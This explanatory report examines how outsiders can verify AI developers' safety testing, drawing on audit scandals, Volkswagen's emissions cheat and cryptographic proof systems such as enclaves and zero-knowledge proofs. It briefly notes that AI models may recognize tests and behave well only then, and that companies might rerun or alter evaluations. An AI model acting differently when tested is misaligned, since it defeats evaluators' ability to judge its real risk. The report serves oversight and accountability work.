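Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes an economic model in which a manager who finds a safety defect decides whether to tell a worker. If the reward for whistleblowing is moderate, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect. A very large reward makes the worker more likely to report it, so the manager keeps quiet and the defect may remain. The model has not been compared with real companies, but an AI developer could easily do the same by showing dangerous test results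 to five people instead of a hundred.

A reward program also needs officials who can act on the reports. A research review covered by Investment Executive found that American programs work largely because regulators have the power and resources to follow up. Even those regulators are stretched. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and the agencies that run such programs cut their staff by 17% to 25% last year, according to the law firm Outten & Golden.

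The main obstacle to paying AI whistleblowers a share of recovered money is that a skipped safety test usually leads to no recovery. Medicare can add up what it overpaid, but a risk of catastrophe has no comparable dollar amount, and SB 53's fines are too small to fund a reward that would persuade employees to report. The False Claims Act might already apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency by claiming to have run a safety test that it never ran. An employee could then argue that the company had obtained the government's money by deception.

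### Enron, Wirecard and the auditors' overseers

Arthur Andersen had extensive access to Enron as its auditor, with staff working permanently in the energy company's Houston headquarters, much as embedded assessors now work inside AI developers. Enron nevertheless hid large debts in separate partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so a quarrel with the client would have been expensive.

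Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that Andersen had not lost market share before the Enron scandal, although people knew the quality of its work had declined. Concern for its reputation seems to have restrained Andersen less than one would expect, given that few companies would want an auditor that nobody trusts. Andersen had even promoted a partner whom the SEC suspended for improper conduct in an earlier case.

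The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for the body that Brundage and colleagues propose to oversee AI auditors. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of directors, though the company still pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

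In a study by Dyck and colleagues, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% before the reforms to 24% after them. Dyck and colleagues link the rise to a new auditing standard of October 2002, which made auditors more responsible for looking for fraud. But auditors exposed only about 16 frauds in the whole study, and the new board, the new standard and Andersen's collapse all came at nearly the same time. The rise is therefore weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

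Germany had a public body overseeing auditors when Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. For several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money.

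The Financial Times had been questioning Wirecard's accounts for years, with help from a former company lawyer. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 with a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters. After Wirecard collapsed, Germany gave the regulator stronger powers, required listed companies to change auditors at least every ten years and increased auditors' liability. In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined Wirecard's auditor, EY, €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

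An auditor can therefore have the right to see the evidence and still not ask for it, or ask only the company. AI auditors face the same temptation, and often have no outside party like the bank to ask. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts of the Hugging Face hack were unedited. If a company rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider may have records that an auditor could compare with the company's. This would help the audit reach a higher AI Assurance Level.

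An overseer of AI auditors would also find it harder to tell good auditors from bad ones than an overseer of financial auditors does. Some companies correct their accounts or go bankrupt every year, and each case can reveal a careless audit. AI catastrophes may be too rare to provide such evidence. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that good audits would halve that chance. Over five years, the chance of no disaster is 61% without the audits (0.99⁵⁰) and 78% with them (0.995⁵⁰). Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the audits work, so the overseer would have to judge auditors on more frequent events, such as the mistakes a second team finds in their reports.

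### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen, the German carmaker, deceived regulators without needing a lenient auditor. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds, and the software checked for signs of this, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. When it detected a test, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

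Outsiders exposed this by measuring the same gases on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The engineers, who had not been looking for cheating, published the results in May 2014.

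The discrepancy showed that the laboratory results did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road, but it did not explain why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for repair in December 2014, but California's regulators then found that their emissions were still too high.

AI models that recognize tests create a similar problem, even if no engineer intended it. This makes the cause harder to find, because there may be no incriminating code or email. The remedy is also harder to copy, because a language model may respond to signs of a test that the testers never thought of. Volkswagen's software checked a short list of signs, and driving on a real road removed them all.

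The closest equivalent to a road test is studying what a model does in ordinary use. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model they run themselves, but for a closed model the developer holds most of the records. Ordinary use may also reveal little about rare dangers. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, so testing three cars was enough to detect the problem, whereas a model might do something catastrophic once in many millions of conversations.

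Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its diesel models for the next year. The engineers' road tests, published sixteen months earlier, had not been enough on their own to make it confess. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU's AI Office has comparable leverage over an AI developer because it can restrict or recall a model. SB 53 gives California no such power, so an outsider who found a similar discrepancy there would have to hope that the attorney general sued.

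## Technical proof that a test was run

Auditors often have to trust a company's records, as METR did at OpenAI. Cryptography could replace some of that trust. A developer could prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without showing anyone the model. Researchers have tried this on commercial models, but no developer seems to have published the result of a danger test with such a proof.

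### Three tools

A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard program turns a file of any size, such as a model's weights, into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows how to recover the file from the string or make a second file that matches it. A company that publishes the string therefore commits itself to that exact file without revealing it. If the file is short enough to guess, such as a one-line safety threshold, the company has to add random characters to it before running the program.

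Publishing a fingerprint of test logs costs almost nothing, and it would have settled part of the argument about Grok 4. If xAI had posted one in July 2025, it could have shown the logs to an auditor in August and proved that they existed at the launch. The logs could still have been false, since a company can also fingerprint a forged file.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that runs a program sealed off from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also uses secret numbers built in at the factory to sign a list of fingerprints of the software it is running, and this signed list is called an attestation. Some trust is still required, because the cloud provider and the chip maker could defeat the system together (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

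A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else. A company could prove that the model weights matching a given fingerprint produced a particular answer to a question, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

### A sealed test, step by step

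The protocol below follows Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, with some details from Trask's group.

1. **The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights.** From then on it cannot swap the model unnoticed. Outsiders still have to trust that this is the model customers will get.

2. **The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the hidden questions and the grading program.** This proves that the evaluator didn't change them after seeing the score. Secrecy stops the company from training on the questions, a real danger, since Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. But the public has to trust the evaluator to have written good questions, at least until it retires the test and publishes them.

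3. **One side starts an enclave, and both check its attestation.** They can rebuild the software from public source code and compare fingerprints. Each then sends its files in a form that only the enclave can decrypt. The attestation proves that the enclave is running the agreed program, provided the chip is sound and its maker honest. The company may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model. In that case the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

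4. **The enclave runs the test and signs the result.** The signed statement links the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the grading program, and goes into a public log. It proves that this model got this score on this test, which covers the first two parts of a claim of internal testing. It doesn't prove that this was the only attempt. The protocol gives no protection against blocked messages, so a company that hosted the enclave could hold back a bad result and run the test again. The enclave does publish a signed key before it receives the model. If the log kept those keys, an abandoned run would appear as a start without a result.

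5. **Users check the model they are talking to.** The company serves the model from another enclave, which stops if the weights don't match the fingerprint in the log. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the tested weights and their score. Users still have to trust the system prompt and the filters, unless the fingerprint covers those too.

Hardly anyone can take the last step yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the interfaces of four vendors, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found in September that none offered customers such attestations. Anthropic has published research on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. Microsoft has gone further. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model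 and its system prompt. Under such a policy, Grok 4's customers could have seen for themselves that xAI changed the prompts within days of release.

If the fingerprint includes the filters, it changes whenever the company updates them, even just to block a jailbreak discovered that day. The company then has no valid score until it repeats the test. This is inconvenient, but the old score was for a system that has since changed.

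### Sealed tests so far

Schnabl and colleagues tried their protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The model ran on ordinary processors inside Amazon's enclaves, at fewer than two tokens a second. Processing 100,000 tokens this way takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80, which is 48 times the price of using a graphics chip without an enclave (8 minutes and 12 cents). The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave slightly more than doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from the slow processors.

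The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 59% on a graphics chip with slightly different settings. The protocol lets a company prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, then use the compressed model's score as an approximation of the full model's. On a test of dangerous abilities, this approximation would understate the risk, because customers would get the more capable full version.

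Sealed graphics chips avoid most of the extra computing time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

Evaluators have taken longer to get a company's own model into an enclave. In a 2024 pilot, the UK government's AI institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The trial that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 was the first to test one organization's proprietary model, which they class as frontier, on another's secret questions. In it, AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, and the industry consortium MLCommons tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a single sealed Nvidia H100 chip. Their questions, which no model had processed before, covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other subjects. Singapore's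 AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

The paper gives no scores, so the trial shows that the method works, but the public learned nothing new about the model. The trial also required more trust than the ideal protocol does. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the service that signed and checked the attestation. Some of its code could not be inspected, because replacing it with public components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, but they are frank about these gaps. They also report that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

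Model size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill at least 13 chips like the one in the trial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that sealed graphics chips could not yet share a job, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would be able to. Trask and colleagues name large sealed clusters as their next milestone.

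### Proofs that need no special hardware

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to turn zero-knowledge proofs of individual answers into a proof of a test score. For a language model with about 250,000 parameters, proving one token took 46 minutes. At that rate, a test with 500 one-token answers would have taken 16 days to prove one answer at a time.

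In November 2026, two groups published proofs for models more than 100,000 times that size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other system and compares the two. FlashProve works on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, and hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default each proof checks a single token, and the system doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely words that most chatbots make.

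Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices, which depend on a number that the client supplies. The company therefore can't keep regenerating an answer until it gets a harmless one. On one graphics chip, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the whole model.

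| Prototype | Model | Reported overhead | Are the weights hidden? | Are the questions hidden from the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes | No |
| Sealed processor, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 48 times the price of a graphics chip | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed graphics chip, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5%, by Nvidia's figure | Yes | Yes, with some trust in Google |
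| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, compressed | 70 to 95 times | Yes | No |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times | Only for a limited number of proofs | No |

The last column shows the main disadvantage of mathematical proofs for safety testing. The company runs the model itself and sees the questions, so the evaluator can keep them secret only until the first test.

At Sable's speed, proving that a test of 3,000 forbidden requests was run would cost about $190 and take 77 hours on one chip, assuming 4,096 tokens per request. That is about the number of requests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Cost is therefore no longer a good excuse for not proving a fixed test on a model of that size. Tests of AI agents are much harder to prove, since a single transcript can run to millions of tokens and the cost per token rises with length.

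A company could save money by proving only some of its answers. South and colleagues suggest proving an answer only when a user or auditor challenges it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead checks a sample of the calculation behind an answer. The company commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few of them. Checking these takes 12 milliseconds, but revealing them exposes some of the weights.

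Spot checks are poor at catching rare failures. Suppose a model gave 10 dangerous answers to 3,000 requests and the company replaced them with refusals in its log. An auditor who demanded proof of 50 random answers would have only about a 15% chance of checking any of the ten altered entries. When dangerous answers are this rare, it is worth requiring proof of all 3,000.

The proofs from both new systems, FlashProve and Sable, also cover a slightly altered model. Ordinary chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. If a company tested the whole-number version and sold the original, the proof would not cover the model its customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to produce proofs for replies from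 models as companies normally run them, including hidden prompts. Its main timing so far is 450 seconds, for a model with 600 million parameters.

Sable's leak doesn't matter for a developer that has already released its weights. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, it warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently. If Z.ai served a version that Sable can handle, it could use Sable to prove to customers which weights it was running.

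### Proving how a company trained a model

A signed score doesn't show how the company made the model, including whether it trained the model on the test questions. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes protocols by which a developer could convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. The developer commits in advance to the random seed for training, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also uses the fact that models temporarily overfit to their training data, so a model that does unusually well on an item has probably just been trained on it. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

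*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half. The proofs took at most 131 seconds, but each covered a challenge of only 512 tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

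Proof covering a whole frontier training run is therefore still far off, so auditors would have to sample. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies sampling to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. The company commits to a record of the work, and the auditor checks parts of it. This should catch a company that skipped much of the work, but it would probably miss a small addition. If a company altered one of 10,000 stages and the auditor checked 100 of them, the chance of finding the change would be 1%. An addition that small could still remove a model's refusals.

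### Counting computing power

None of these proofs can show that a company has no other model. To show that, an auditor would have to account for the company's computing power. The auditor would work out how many operations the company's chips could have performed in a year, subtract the training runs, experiments and customer traffic that the company can document, and ask what happened to the rest. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see how a company allocates its computing power.

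A company with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If it could account for 95% of them, about 6 × 10²⁵ would be missing. A hidden training run of that size would fall below California's threshold but would be six times the EU's. To rule out even one hidden run at the EU threshold, the company would have to account for more than 99% of its computing, and few companies are likely to keep such good records.

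The auditor also needs to know that the count of chips is complete and that the labels for what they ran are correct. Purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use can help check the count. Labels are harder to check, because a company could record a training run as customer traffic. Chips could sign a record of what they ran, or separate devices could monitor them, but much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But these proofs take 70 times as much computing as the original inference, so a company could prove only a small sample of its traffic.

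Even perfect accounts of computing use wouldn't reveal every dangerous model, because fine-tuning a declared model to remove its safeguards takes so little computing that rounding the totals would hide it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave can sign the score from any test, however easy. If the testers gave the model one plain attempt at each question and no tools, the signature proves only that they ran that test. The evaluator can put better prompts and automated attacks into the test program, but sealed tests are still best suited to fixed lists of questions, because a skilled attacker reads each answer before choosing the next attack and can't do so if the enclave releases only a final score. The enclave could release the full answers to the evaluator, as in the Google trial, if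 the company agrees.

Sealing a test also doesn't stop the model from recognizing it and behaving well for that reason.

The hardware is another weak point. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves, including ones that read secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, send the processor malicious interrupts, or give it false information about where its memory is. Some attacks are easier with physical access to the machine, so a company shouldn't host its own test. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, since readers could choose which maker to trust. But it would also make a leak more likely, because one compromised chip is enough to expose the weights or the questions.

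These tools would help with the two highest AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to start piloting. But the company has to take part, and so far only Google and Anthropic have, both of which already publish a lot. SpaceXAI would be a more useful case. A signed result from a sealed test would have let readers check the company's findings on Grok 4.6's hacking ability without learning anything about how the model works. A secretive company may not want to agree to a first test because secrecy would then be a weaker reason to refuse the next one.
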